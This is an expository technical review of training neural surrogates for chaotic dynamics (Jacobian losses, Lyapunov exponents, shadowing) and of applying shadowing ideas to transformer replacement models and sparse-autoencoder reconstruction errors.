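A simple MLP trained with the plain loss learned the rates of change with an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points, but when run freely it produced orbits unlike almost any orbit of the Lorenz equations. Park and colleagues measured the mismatch between long-run distributions with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. On an attractor some tens of units across, training with Jacobians reduced this distance from 18.97 to 0.68 for the MLP, from 1.36 to 0.14 for a residual network, and from 10.54 to 1.31 for a network with Fourier layers. For all three networks, the errors in the learned rates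 of change were comparable under the two losses.

The Lyapunov exponents help locate the fault. The tests also included the three-dimensional Rössler system, another chaotic system with four dimensions, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of unstable waves that becomes 127-dimensional when put on a grid.

| System and exponent | True | Plain loss | With Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, largest | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
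| Lorenz, smallest | −14.52 | −4.82 | −14.54 |
| Rössler, largest | 0.067 | 0.001 | 0.061 |
| Four-dimensional system, largest | 4.00 | 4.14 | 4.38 |
| Four-dimensional system, smallest | −48.02 | −29.95 | −48.02 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, largest | 0.304 | 0.165 | 0.290 |

The plainly trained Lorenz model stretches errors at about the right rate but contracts them far too slowly. This is probably because the Lorenz equations pull orbits towards the attractor so strongly that the training points lie almost on a surface. The points contain very little information about what happens to a state slightly off that surface, and the plain loss barely constrains the network's derivatives in that direction. The Jacobian term supplies this information. Park and colleagues also added training points from the approach to the attractor, but that did not correct the plain model's statistics.

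Matching Jacobians did not improve every estimate. In the four-dimensional system, the plainly trained model estimated the largest exponent more accurately. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, matching Jacobians brought more than half of the first 64 exponents, but far from all, within 10% of their true values. Plain training did so for only two.

### What the theorem assumes

Park and colleagues back these results with a theorem about the learned map's long-run distribution. It has three conditions:

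1. The true system is uniformly hyperbolic.
2. With high probability, a long orbit of the learned map has small errors in both value and Jacobian at every step. These errors count at the points that the learned map visits, which may differ from the training points.
3. With high probability, the shadow of that orbit is typical, or nearly so: its long-run distribution lies within a small distance $\varepsilon_2$ of the true physical measure $\mu$.

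The first two conditions give a shadow within some distance $\varepsilon$. Write $\mu_g$ for the long-run distribution of the learned orbit, $\mu_{\text{sh}}$ for that of its shadow and $W$ for the Wasserstein distance. The triangle inequality then gives

$$W(\mu_g,\mu)\;\le\;W(\mu_g,\mu_{\text{sh}})+W(\mu_{\text{sh}},\mu)\;\le\;\varepsilon+\varepsilon_2 .$$

The result depends mostly on the third condition, because it assumes that the shadow already has the right statistics. Park and colleagues name this as a limitation. They also say that the plain loss fails because small errors in value don't guarantee a shadow, but the shadowing theorem doesn't support this explanation. In a uniformly hyperbolic system, any orbit with small one-step errors (a pseudo-orbit) has a shadow, whatever the learned map's derivatives are.

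A better explanation is that wrong derivatives undermine the other conditions. An orbit that contracts too slowly can drift into regions where the network had no training data, and its one-step errors may be large there. The plucked tent map shows that an orbit can have tiny one-step errors and a very close shadow and still give the wrong averages because the slopes are wrong. When the Jacobians match too, the learned map is a small, smooth change to the true one, which can shift the averages only a little if the system has linear response.

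Matching Jacobians also failed on the plucked tent map. With $s=0.8$ and $n=3$, the true exponent is 0.32. The model trained with Jacobians had an exponent of 0.50, even though it reproduced the map reasonably well, and the model trained without them had 0.58. Park and colleagues suggest atypical shadows as a possible cause. But the map is also hard to learn because its steepness jumps back and forth between 10 and 1.1, and a network that rounds the corners would have the wrong exponent even without atypical shadows. At $s=0.2$, where the jumps are much smaller, the true exponent is 0.67 and both models came close, with 0.63 for the one trained with Jacobians and 0.68 for the one trained without.

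Their experiments also include the reverse failure. They fitted a generative model, a neural differential equation with random noise in a hidden state space, to 614,400 points from Lorenz orbits. It reproduced the long-run distribution well and had a largest exponent of 0.84. With the noise switched off, the exponent was −0.44, so the deterministic part of the model was not chaotic. The noise was producing the irregular motion that comes from stretching in the Lorenz equations.

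### Local information without known Jacobians

Matching Jacobians requires knowing them, and they are unknown for a real system observed from outside. One substitute is to train with a loss over several steps instead of one. The Jacobians determine how errors carry over from one step to the next, so this loss contains some information about derivatives. When Park and colleagues trained Lorenz models on stretches of 50 steps, the Wasserstein distance for the MLP fell from 18.97 to 1.42. However, the smallest exponent stayed near −10, well short of −14.5, and training became unstable unless they chose the number of steps carefully.

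*Watch your neighbors* (Ko, Giraldo and Lee, 2026) estimates the local stretching from the data. For each data point, it collects other points in a surrounding shell and follows them over the next steps. The model should stretch and flatten each region as the system does, so the loss compares the model's endpoints with the observed ones. The shell leaves out the nearest neighbours because measurement noise obscures their movement. Its inner radius is eight times the noise level, and the shell contains 5% of all points on average.

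Ko and colleagues tested this on systems with three, four and six dimensions, each with 50 noisy trajectories of 1,000 points. They compared their method with plain training over ten steps and with DySLIM, which adds a penalty for differences in the overall distribution. With noise at 1% of the data's standard deviation, all three methods recovered the attractor. At 10%, plain training on the Lorenz equations still gave a moderately accurate rate of change over most of the attractor, but they describe its Jacobians as "completely erroneous", and its long-run distribution was the worst of the three. Their method had the most accurate Jacobians and exponents throughout. DySLIM's long-run distributions were slightly better than theirs, so a model with less accurate Jacobians can still reproduce long-run statistics better if its training targets them directly.

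### When training rewards less chaos

A model that also predicts its own uncertainty can go wrong in another way, which Herz, Pals and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling*. Suppose that the model forecasts a bell-shaped cloud of possible states with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Omega$. If the true state turns out to be $x$, the usual loss is

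$$\tfrac12\log\det\Omega+\tfrac12\,(x-\mu)^{\!\top}\Omega^{-1}(x-\mu)+\text{constant}.$$

The first term penalizes wide clouds, and the second penalizes forecasts that miss by more than the model expected. In a chaotic system, correct stretching widens the cloud, because the model computes the cloud's growth from the same Jacobians that govern the motion. For a tent map with slope $a$, the first term grows by $\log a$ per step, so lowering the slope from 2 to 1.5 reduces it by about 2.9 over ten steps. The second term should discourage lowering the slope, but the calculation treats the map as linear and so overestimates the cloud's width. With a slope of 2, the calculated width grows a thousandfold in ten steps, while the true states can't leave the interval. In a test on a noisy tent map, the loss was lowest at a slope below the true one.

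The effect was severe in the Lorenz-96 system, a simple model of the atmosphere, with 20 dimensions and added noise. Herz and colleagues began with a deterministic network that already partly imitated the system. The divergence between its long-run distribution and the true one was 0.71, and the sum of its positive Lyapunov exponents was off by 2.77. Training it on forecasts over many steps without new observations raised the divergence to 2.65 and the error in the exponents to 4.87. Small differences between the network's states no longer grew in any direction. With the network's learned noise switched on, the divergence was only 0.69, so someone who looked only at noisy runs might not notice that the chaos was gone.

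Their remedy corrects the forecast with each new observation before making the next forecast, as a Kalman filter does, which keeps the cloud from growing very wide. This reduced the error in the exponents to 0.81. They repeated the comparison with DynaMix, a large pretrained model of dynamical systems, on 13 systems it had not seen. Training without corrections increased the divergence of DynaMix's long-run behaviour by 30%, while training with the filter increased it by 1%.

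Neither a low one-step error nor a good probabilistic score over a short horizon guarantees that a learned dynamics model will have the right long-run statistics. Extra training can also damage a model that is already good. On the three-dimensional Lorenz equations, where the deterministic network was accurate from the start, Herz and colleagues got better results by keeping it fixed and fitting only the noise around it.

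## Does shadowing apply to a network with replaced layers?

A replacement model is also a learned substitute, but it runs for a few dozen layers instead of thousands of time steps. If we treat depth as time, the original network's layers $F_1,\dots,F_L$ are the true equations, and the replacement's forward pass is an approximate solution to them. Shadowing then suggests a more lenient test than comparing the two networks on the same prompt. The replacement may differ from the original on that prompt and still stay close at every layer to a computation that the original carries out from a slightly different starting activation.

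No paper published by December 2026 seems to apply this test to replacement models. Farid's review maps fifteen concepts from nonlinear dynamics onto language models, but shadowing is not one of them. Elsewhere in machine learning, *Shadowing Properties of Optimization Algorithms* (2019) applies shadowing to the steps of an optimizer. The closest precedent is *Embracing the chaos* (Xu and Campbell, 2023), which applies it to normalizing flows, stacks of invertible layers that turn samples from a simple distribution into samples from a complicated one. The argument for replacement models has to be derived from the general theory.

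### Replaced layers as one-step errors

Let $r_0$ be the embedded prompt at all token positions and $r_\ell$ the replacement's residual stream after layer $\ell$. The one-step error compares each state with what the original's layer would have made of the state before it:

$$e_\ell = r_\ell - F_\ell(r_{\ell-1}).$$

The full replacement keeps the original's attention, so both networks compute the same MLP input from $r_{\ell-1}$. They differ only in the MLP's output, so $e_\ell$ is the reconstruction error at that layer, measured on the replacement's own stream. If no $e_\ell$ is longer than $\delta$, the forward pass is a $\delta$-pseudo-orbit of the original network. This also holds for a cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to several later layers, because the definition concerns only the sequence of states. But published reconstruction errors don't give $\delta$, since researchers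 usually measure them on the original's activations.

A shadow is an exact run of the original, $s_\ell = F_\ell(s_{\ell-1})$, that stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $r_\ell$ at every layer. The usual way of finding one rests on three assumptions:

- The original's layers are smooth. The replacement's need not be, so the thresholds in its features do no harm.
- The errors are small enough that the original's Jacobians hardly change between $r_\ell$ and $s_\ell$.
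- The start $s_0$ may be any vector, whether or not some text produces it.

The last two are doubtful for language models.

### Ten layers by hand

An example network has ten linear layers, each of which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. Its replacement makes an error of $+0.01$ in both coordinates at every layer. After $n$ layers, the gap between the replacement and the original is $0.01\,(2^n-1)$ in the first coordinate and $0.02\,(1-2^{-n})$ in the second. If the original instead starts with its first coordinate raised by 0.01, this shift grows to $0.01\cdot 2^n$, which is always 0.01 more than the replacement's gap in that coordinate.

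| After layer | Gap to the original, doubled direction | Distance to the shifted run, doubled direction | Gap to the original, halved direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.0194 |
| 8 | 2.55 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| 10 | 10.23 | 0.01 | 0.01998 |

On the same input, the two networks end 10.23 apart. But the exact network's run from the shifted start stays within 0.0224 of the replacement's run throughout, counting both directions. The halved direction needs no shift because its errors decay. *Shadowing Properties of Optimization Algorithms* gives the general rule that, for a map that contracts everywhere, the exact orbit from the same start already shadows the approximate one.

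The shift has to be accurate. If it is 1% too large, the excess of 0.0001 grows 1,024-fold and adds about 0.1 to the output. This still requires much less precision than following the tripling map for 100 steps, which takes 50 decimal places.

In a real transformer, a residual connection passes the stream on unchanged by default. To model this, we can add a third coordinate to the stack that neither grows nor shrinks. Ten errors of 0.01 add up to 0.10 in that coordinate, and any shift of the starting point persists to the end. The best exact run therefore starts 0.05 above the replacement run and ends 0.05 below it. In such a neutral direction, a shadow can only halve the worst gap, and its distance grows in proportion to depth. Many directions in a transformer may be close to neutral, and these probably limit how close a shadow can get more than the strongly stretched directions do.

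### Searching for a shadow in a real network

Write $c_\ell = s_\ell - r_\ell$ for the correction that turns the replacement's state into the shadow's. With $J_\ell$ for the Jacobian of the original's layer at $r_{\ell-1}$, the corrections approximately obey

$$c_\ell = J_\ell\,c_{\ell-1} - e_\ell .$$

Hayes and Jackson solve the same equation for chaotic systems by first splitting every step into expanding and contracting directions. A network comes with no such split, but least squares does without one. Among all sequences that obey the equation, it picks the one with the smallest total

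$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\|c_\ell\|^2 .$$

The change of the starting activation, $c_0$, determines all later corrections, so it is the only real unknown. Let $\Phi_\ell=J_\ell\cdots J_1$, with $\Phi_0$ the identity, and let $g_\ell = J_\ell\,g_{\ell-1}+e_\ell$ be the accumulated gap, with $g_0=0$. Then $c_\ell=\Phi_\ell c_0-g_\ell$, and the best change of start solves

$$\Big(\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Phi_\ell^{\top}\Phi_\ell\Big)\,c_0=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Phi_\ell^{\top}g_\ell .$$

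In the ten-layer stack, this gives a shift of 0.00999 in both directions. In the doubled direction, the exact run starts above the replacement and ends 0.005 below it. In the halved direction, the shift brings the two runs slightly closer in the early layers and then shrinks towards zero. Giving $\|c_0\|^2$ extra weight in the sum can help find the smallest change of start that still gives a tolerable fit.

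Wang, Hu and Blonigan (2012) introduced the method in *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations* to calculate how the long-run averages of a chaotic system respond to a change in a parameter. Differentiating an ordinary simulation of the Lorenz equations can give an answer more than $10^{100}$ times too large, because the derivative grows exponentially with the length of the run. They therefore dropped the fixed starting point and looked for the exact trajectory closest to a reference trajectory, allowing time to stretch or compress along it. This solution changes only slightly when the parameter does, however long the trajectory.

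The algebra also applies to networks, but Wang and colleagues' justification for letting the starting point move does not. They assume that only infinitely long averages matter and that the system is ergodic, meaning that these averages don't depend on where it starts. Neither assumption holds for a language model, which stops after its last layer and whose output is supposed to depend on the prompt.

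For a real network, the search would go as follows:

1. Run the replacement on a prompt and store its stream after every layer.
2. Pass each stored state through the original's next layer, and subtract the result from the replacement's next state to get $e_\ell$.
3. Solve the least-squares problem. With 16 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, $c_0$ has 65,536 entries and a single Jacobian more than four billion. Iterative solvers avoid storing it, because they need only its products with vectors, which automatic differentiation supplies.
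4. Run the original from $r_0+c_0$ and measure its distance from the replacement at every layer, relative to the length of the stream there.
5. If the distance is larger than the linear equations predict, linearize again around the corrected states and repeat.

The fourth step is much easier than its counterpart in chaos theory. A simulation may run for millions of steps, so proving that its shadow exists takes special methods such as containment. A language model has at most about a hundred layers, so we can check for a shadow, up to rounding error, by running the model once from a modified start.

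Xu and Campbell also provide a guarantee that needs no such run. Collect the differences $c_\ell-J_\ell c_{\ell-1}$ for all layers into one large matrix $A$ acting on the whole sequence of corrections, and let $\lambda$ be 1 divided by the smallest singular value of $A$. Let $M$ be an upper limit on the layers' second derivatives near the pseudo-orbit, so that it bounds how quickly their Jacobians change. Their theorem is

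$$2M\lambda^2\delta\le 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{a shadow exists within } \varepsilon=2\lambda\delta .$$

For the ten-layer stack, $M=0$, $\lambda\approx1.86$ and $\delta\approx0.0141$, which guarantees a shadow within 0.052. The least-squares solution stays within 0.022.

The experiments compared flows run in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic with the same flows run with 2,048-bit numbers, which stood in for the exact result. The error grew exponentially, and in two synthetic examples it was as large as the target distribution after fewer than 100 layers. Averages over the samples were still only about 1% off, which the theorem explains. With one-step errors of about $10^{-14}$, the computed shadowing distance stayed below $10^{-10}$ in flows of more than 1,000 layers and grew roughly in proportion to depth. These flows repeat a single layer, although the theorem allows every layer to be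 different.

Replacement models make much larger errors than rounding does. We measure lengths in units of the normal variation of an MLP's output and assume that this variation is similar across layers. For a transcoder that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, $\delta$ is then at least about 0.45. In a neutral direction over 18 layers, $\lambda$ is about 6, and the theorem applies only if $M$ is at most 0.03. With rounding errors of $10^{-14}$, $M$ could be 45 trillion times larger. Such a small $M$ is implausible for a language model, given the flat regions with sharp edges that Janiak and colleagues found. A shadow may still exist when the theorem's condition fails, but then only the search can find it.

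### Few layers, all of them different

The existence of a shadow is remarkable in an infinitely long run but trivial in a finite network, because the original's own run on the prompt is always within some finite distance of the replacement's. The important quantities are how much closer the shadow is to the replacement's run than the original's run is, and how far the shadow's starting point had to move. Farid points out more generally that depth provides only between 6 and about 100 steps, so ideas that depend on a long-time limit need finite versions.

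The least-squares problem already uses a separate Jacobian for every step, so it is unaffected by each layer being a different map. But while the cat map stretches the same direction at every step, the most stretched directions of neighbouring layers in trained transformers hardly line up, so an error may grow in one layer and shrink in the next. In long simulations, directions that alternate in this way eventually end a shadow. Over a few dozen layers, they may only increase the shadow's distance, but nobody has measured by how much.

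### Layers without an inverse

Constructing a shadow backwards requires finding, for a given state, an earlier state that the layer maps to it. *Shadowing Lemma and Chaotic Orbit Determination* (2015) recounts that Anosov and Bowen proved their theorem for invertible maps, but a transformer layer isn't necessarily invertible. For expanding maps, at least, a global inverse isn't needed, since *Ground States are generically a Periodic Orbit* (2013) proves the shadowing lemma for them using only local inverses.

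Some earlier state always exists in a transformer, as Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. Modern layers normalize their input before processing it, so they have the form $x + f(N(x))$, where $N$ is the normalization. Normalized vectors have limited length, which means that $f(N(x))$ can never be longer than some maximum $m$. To reach a target $t$, we need a state with

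$$x = t - f(N(x)).$$

The right-hand side is continuous and maps a large enough ball into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some $x$ in the ball satisfies the equation.

However, the proof only shows that $x$ is within $m$ of the target, and $m$ is the largest output the layer can produce. There may also be several solutions, none of them near the replacement's state. The logistic map fails in a similar way, since no point maps to a value above its maximum.

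The result extends to whole transformers if we can choose the starting embeddings freely. Jiang and Haghtalab found a starting embedding from which GPT-2's last layer decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which cannot have been in its training data. By the same reasoning, some exact run of the original network can reproduce a replacement's final state even when that state is nonsense. Matching the output is therefore evidence that the replacement is faithful only if the exact run starts close to the prompt and the intermediate states also match.

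The least-squares search never inverts a layer. Setting $c_0=0$ always satisfies its equations and gives the accumulated gap as the distance, so the search can only match or reduce that total. If a layer erases a direction, changing the start can't correct errors made in that direction at or after that layer. Those errors remain part of the shadowing distance until later layers shrink them.

### A start that matches no text

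A pendulum can start at any angle, but a language model can start only from one of finitely many prompts, because its vocabulary and context length are finite. Text therefore reaches only isolated points in the continuous space of hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, for almost all weights, different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token, even though components such as normalization can map different inputs to the same output. In the paper's billions of comparisons across six models, no two prompts produced the same state.

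*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a vector drawn from a continuous distribution to a model's activations almost surely gives activations that no prompt produces. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a shadow, because its shift is determined by the replacement's errors rather than drawn at random. A match would still be very unlikely. The paper doesn't settle how close shifted activations come to those of real prompts.

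For that reason, a shadow does not show what the original would do with a slightly reworded prompt. What it shows depends on how far its start has shifted. Suppose the replacement completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Houston". If a close shadow gives the same answer and its start has moved 1% of the way from the embedding of "capital" to that of another word, then a tiny change in that embedding is enough for the original to make the same mistake. The disagreement comes from the original's own sensitivity near this prompt. If the start has moved 80% of the way, the shadow has in effect answered another question. If there is no close shadow, the replacement has passed through states that the original doesn't reach from anywhere near this prompt. Ordinary measures of output faithfulness would count all three cases as the same error.

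### Errors with a pattern, and averages over prompts

Rounding errors look roughly random, whereas a transcoder makes similar errors on similar inputs. The shadowing bound covers the worst case, so it still limits the distance to the shadow when the errors follow a pattern. But patterned errors can make averages wrong. For a layer stack, these averages are taken over prompts because there is no long run to average over.

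Xu and Campbell have a bound for averages over starting points. Let $f$ be a quantity that never exceeds $U$ in absolute value and changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. If the starts follow a distribution $q$ and the starts of their shadows follow $q_{\text{sh}}$, the average of $f$ at the last layer differs between the exact and the inexact stack by at most

$$K\varepsilon + 2U\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(q_{\text{sh}},q).$$

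The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A flow's starting points come from a smooth distribution, which can overlap almost completely with a slightly shifted copy of itself. Prompts, however, are isolated points, and if the shifted starting points fall between them, the two distributions do not overlap. Then $D_{\mathrm{TV}}=1$ and the bound is at least $2U$, so any two networks satisfy it.

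In the ten-layer stack, the average can fail, not just the bound. If the replacement adds 0.01 at every layer on every prompt, each run has a shadow within 0.0224, but the average output is off by 10.23. If the errors are instead positive on half of the prompts and negative on the other half, the average is exactly right, although each output is off by as much as before. So the averages are right only if the effects of the shifts cancel across prompts. This closely resembles the problem of atypical shadows in chaotic systems.

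The errors are likely to cancel only partly. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the reconstruction error to dictionaries that are too small to hold a feature for every concept the model represents. When a feature is missing, every prompt that needs it lacks much the same contribution, so the resulting shifts probably point in similar directions.

### The local replacement model needs no shadow

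The local replacement model adds back the missing part of each MLP's output, so on the prompt it was built for, it makes no one-step errors and follows the original network's trajectory exactly. It corrects every layer instead of shifting the starting point, much as Corless accounts for numerical error by changing the equations.

In the ten-layer stack, the local model would use 20 constants to subtract 0.01 from each coordinate at each layer. The first layer's constant for the doubled direction prevents 5.12 of the final gap of 10.23 by itself. An attribution graph would show these constants as unexplained error nodes with a large influence on the output.

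The local model would match the original in every activation even if the transcoder had learned nothing. If the transcoder output zero everywhere, the error nodes would carry every MLP's full output. The useful measure is how much of the computation goes through features. In one example graph, which Ameisen and colleagues built with their largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began at error nodes.

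On unusual prompts, error nodes can outnumber the feature nodes. One prompt, written with scrambled capitals and spelling, asked for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

### Claims that a close shadow would support

A close shadow would support claims about the original network's states. Suppose that at some layer the replacement's stream has a component of 5 along a unit vector that represents Texas, and the shadow stays within 0.5 of that stream. The original's shifted run then has a component between 4.5 and 5.5 there, because the components of two vectors along a direction can't differ by more than the distance between the vectors. If the replacement's stream represents Texas before Austin, so does the original's when it starts from the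 shifted point, as long as both components are well above the shadowing distance.

A shadow supports a claim about the prompt itself only if the original reacts little to the shift. Researchers can check this by comparing the shadow with the original's ordinary run, which they need for any comparison anyway. If the two runs agree, the replacement was already close to the original on the prompt, and the shadow adds little. The shadow is most useful when the outputs disagree, because researchers can then use it to distinguish a prompt on which the original is nearly undecided from one on which the replacement does something foreign to the original.

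Even a perfect shadow doesn't show that two networks use the same mechanism. The transcoder that learned (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) as a lookup table makes no one-step errors, so every run is its own shadow at distance zero, with no shift. But shadowing compares only the states that the two networks pass through without intervention, and these networks respond differently to interventions.

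## What does the reconstruction error of a single layer do to the output?

If researchers replace only one site in a network, the formula for the final gap has a single term, which is the error at that site carried through all the later layers. These experiments can test whether a reconstruction error does as much damage as expected from its size. In most of them, researchers insert a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into the residual stream. This is a more drastic change than swapping one MLP for a transcoder, because the stream contains everything the earlier layers have written. The results therefore apply to replacement models only indirectly.

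### Worse than a random error of the same length

Wes Gurnee ran the experiment that started the discussion in March 2024. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, and the SAEs were public ones with 32 features per dimension. On 2 million tokens, Gurnee replaced the activation $x$ at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. The comparison was a random point at the same distance from the true activation,

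$$x_{\text{rand}} = x + \|\hat x - x\|\,u,$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length 1. If only the length of an error mattered, both substitutions would do equal damage. Instead, the reconstruction did about 2 to 4.5 times as much at every layer, in KL divergence and in loss.

Gurnee checked several simple explanations for why SAE reconstructions do more damage than random points at the same distance. A sparsity penalty pushes feature activations down, so reconstructions tend to be too short, but correcting their length did not close the gap. When Gurnee changed only the token at position 32, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage there as a random error, so similar errors adding up across neighbouring tokens can't be the whole explanation. The whole distribution of KL values had shifted, so a few extreme cases did not drive the average. Some reconstructions did about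 as much damage as a typical point among 500 random ones at the same distance, while others did far more than any of them. Rare tokens were no worse than common ones. Tokens with a large gap at one layer mostly had a large gap at other layers, so some tokens in context seem to be hard for SAEs in general.

Reconstruction errors from sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention heads did only 0.9 to 1.7 times as much damage as random errors. This comparison is closer to what happens in a replacement model, which also swaps single components.

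Gurnee had no firm explanation, but people discussing the result proposed three. The first was that an SAE may omit some features entirely, and removing a real feature matters more than adding noise. The second was that later layers may read the activation along particular directions and be unaffected by small values there. A random error spreads thinly over all directions and falls below that threshold, while an SAE's error concentrates on a few. If so, the damage might even be a sign that the dictionary has found the right directions. But then nearly every reconstruction should do more harm than random noise, and many did not. The third was that random errors were an unfair comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

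### A more realistic random error

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the third proposal. They first confirmed Gurnee's result with random directions. Then they used the direction from one artificial activation to another, drawing both with the same mean and covariance as real activations. In a second version, they used the difference between two real activations from other text. An earlier baseline was also an unfair comparison because it pointed from the original activation towards another one, which partly erases the original and turned out to be especially harmful.

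Most of the excess disappeared against the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs of different sparsity did nearly the same damage as the covariance-matched errors. The match varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. They plot the results for each layer but give no overall number for the remaining gap. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) says in its summary of the reply that the effect disappears, which is fair for layer 6 but too strong for the model as a whole.

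The reply makes SAE errors look less strange by raising the estimate of how much damage an ordinary error of the same length would do. The reconstruction still does the same damage to GPT-2's predictions.

### Why direction matters

For a small error $e$, a second-order approximation gives its effect on the output. Let $J$ be the Jacobian from the replaced site to the logits and $p$ the original next-token probabilities. Then

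$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, e^{\top} G\, e, \qquad G = J^{\top}\!\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\right)J .$$

The matrix $G$ gives a weight to every direction, and the squared-error loss in effect replaces it with the identity matrix.

Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, "Austin" and "Houston", and that the original model's logit for "Austin" is higher by 1, which gives "Austin" a probability of 0.73. Moving the activation by 1 along some direction $u$ changes this logit gap by 4, and moving it perpendicular to $u$ has no effect. The table shows four errors of length 0.5. Those that affect the gap reduce it.

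| Error of length 0.5 | Part along $u$ | New probability of "Austin" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles to $u$ | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Typical random direction in 768 dimensions | 0.018 | 0.72 | 0.0005 |
| 10% of the squared length along $u$ | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Entirely along $u$ | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

All four rows have the same squared error. The second row is Gurnee's baseline, which does little damage because a random direction in 768 dimensions has on average only $1/768$ of its squared length along $u$. The third row resembles Lee and Heimersheim's baseline if $u$ accounts for a tenth of the variation in real activations. The third row does about 80 times as much damage as the second. The measured ratios are far smaller, presumably because a real network responds to many directions.

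The formula holds only for small errors. When Lee and Heimersheim gradually increased the size of the errors, the KL divergence stayed nearly flat at first and then rose roughly linearly. This pattern resembles the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues describe. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE features lack these flat regions around them, even when their statistics resemble those of real activations. An activation built from a dictionary may therefore be more sensitive to perturbations than the one it approximates.

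### About half of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues looked at what the error contains. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2, in its 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions, and for Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations. With linear regression, they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation itself, which splits the error into two parts:

$$x-\hat x = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x-\hat x-Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}} .$$

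The linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and often about half. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, and for most SAEs a linear function of the activation explained 70–95% of its variance. Prediction was worse in the first and last few layers. The cosine similarity between the linear part and the activation was only about 0.5, so the linear part does more than undo shrinkage, which would require the two to point in the same direction.

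The linear part of the error suggests features that the SAE could learn but hasn't yet, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the middle layers, however, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew with the number of active features fixed. It also looked less like a sum of missing features. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so the split probably doesn't cleanly separate missing features from other sources of error.

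Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts helps explain why larger SAEs fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one constant predicts a large SAE's error on that token quite well. Suppose a small SAE leaves squared errors of 8 and 2 on two tokens, and half of each is nonlinear. A larger SAE that halves only the linear part leaves 6 and 1.5, so the first error is still four times the second. Engels and colleagues found that on individual tokens in Gemma 2 9B, the linear error fell as SAEs got larger while the nonlinear error hardly changed.

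The nonlinear part of the error also affects the output. Engels and colleagues added the linear and nonlinear parts back separately to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the lost performance each restored. Each part restored about as much as its size suggested, the linear part perhaps slightly more. They had little success removing the nonlinear error. A slower, more accurate way of choosing feature activations cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from the preceding components predicted 6–10% of the total error.

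*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs, and a larger share of their error was nonlinear. This fits the idea that an SAE trained on a narrower domain learns more of the missing features, leaving an error made up of what is hard to learn.

We don't know whether the remaining error can reach zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to the errors of SAEs for GPT-4, with a term that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. Their fitted constants put this floor at about 19% of the variance with 64 active features and about 18% with 128. They mention unstructured noise in the activations as a possible source. Another possible source is a concept that the network represents along a curve, such as a count of characters.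 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that approximating a curve more finely may take ever more dictionary entries, but that curvature alone doesn't prove that a floor exists.

### When one direction dominates the variance

The unexplained fraction of variance can be very misleading when a few activations are enormous. Many language models produce massive activations, huge values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, which attract attention from other positions. As a result, a single direction, the first principal component, can carry almost all the variance. If it has a share $w$, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) splits into

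$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} .$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the fraction of total variance they leave unexplained is close to $(1-w)$ times the fraction they leave unexplained outside that direction, where $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The total unexplained fraction was about 890 times smaller than the fraction outside that direction. In GPT-2, with $w=0.97$, SAEs that explained 99.6% of the total variance left about 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

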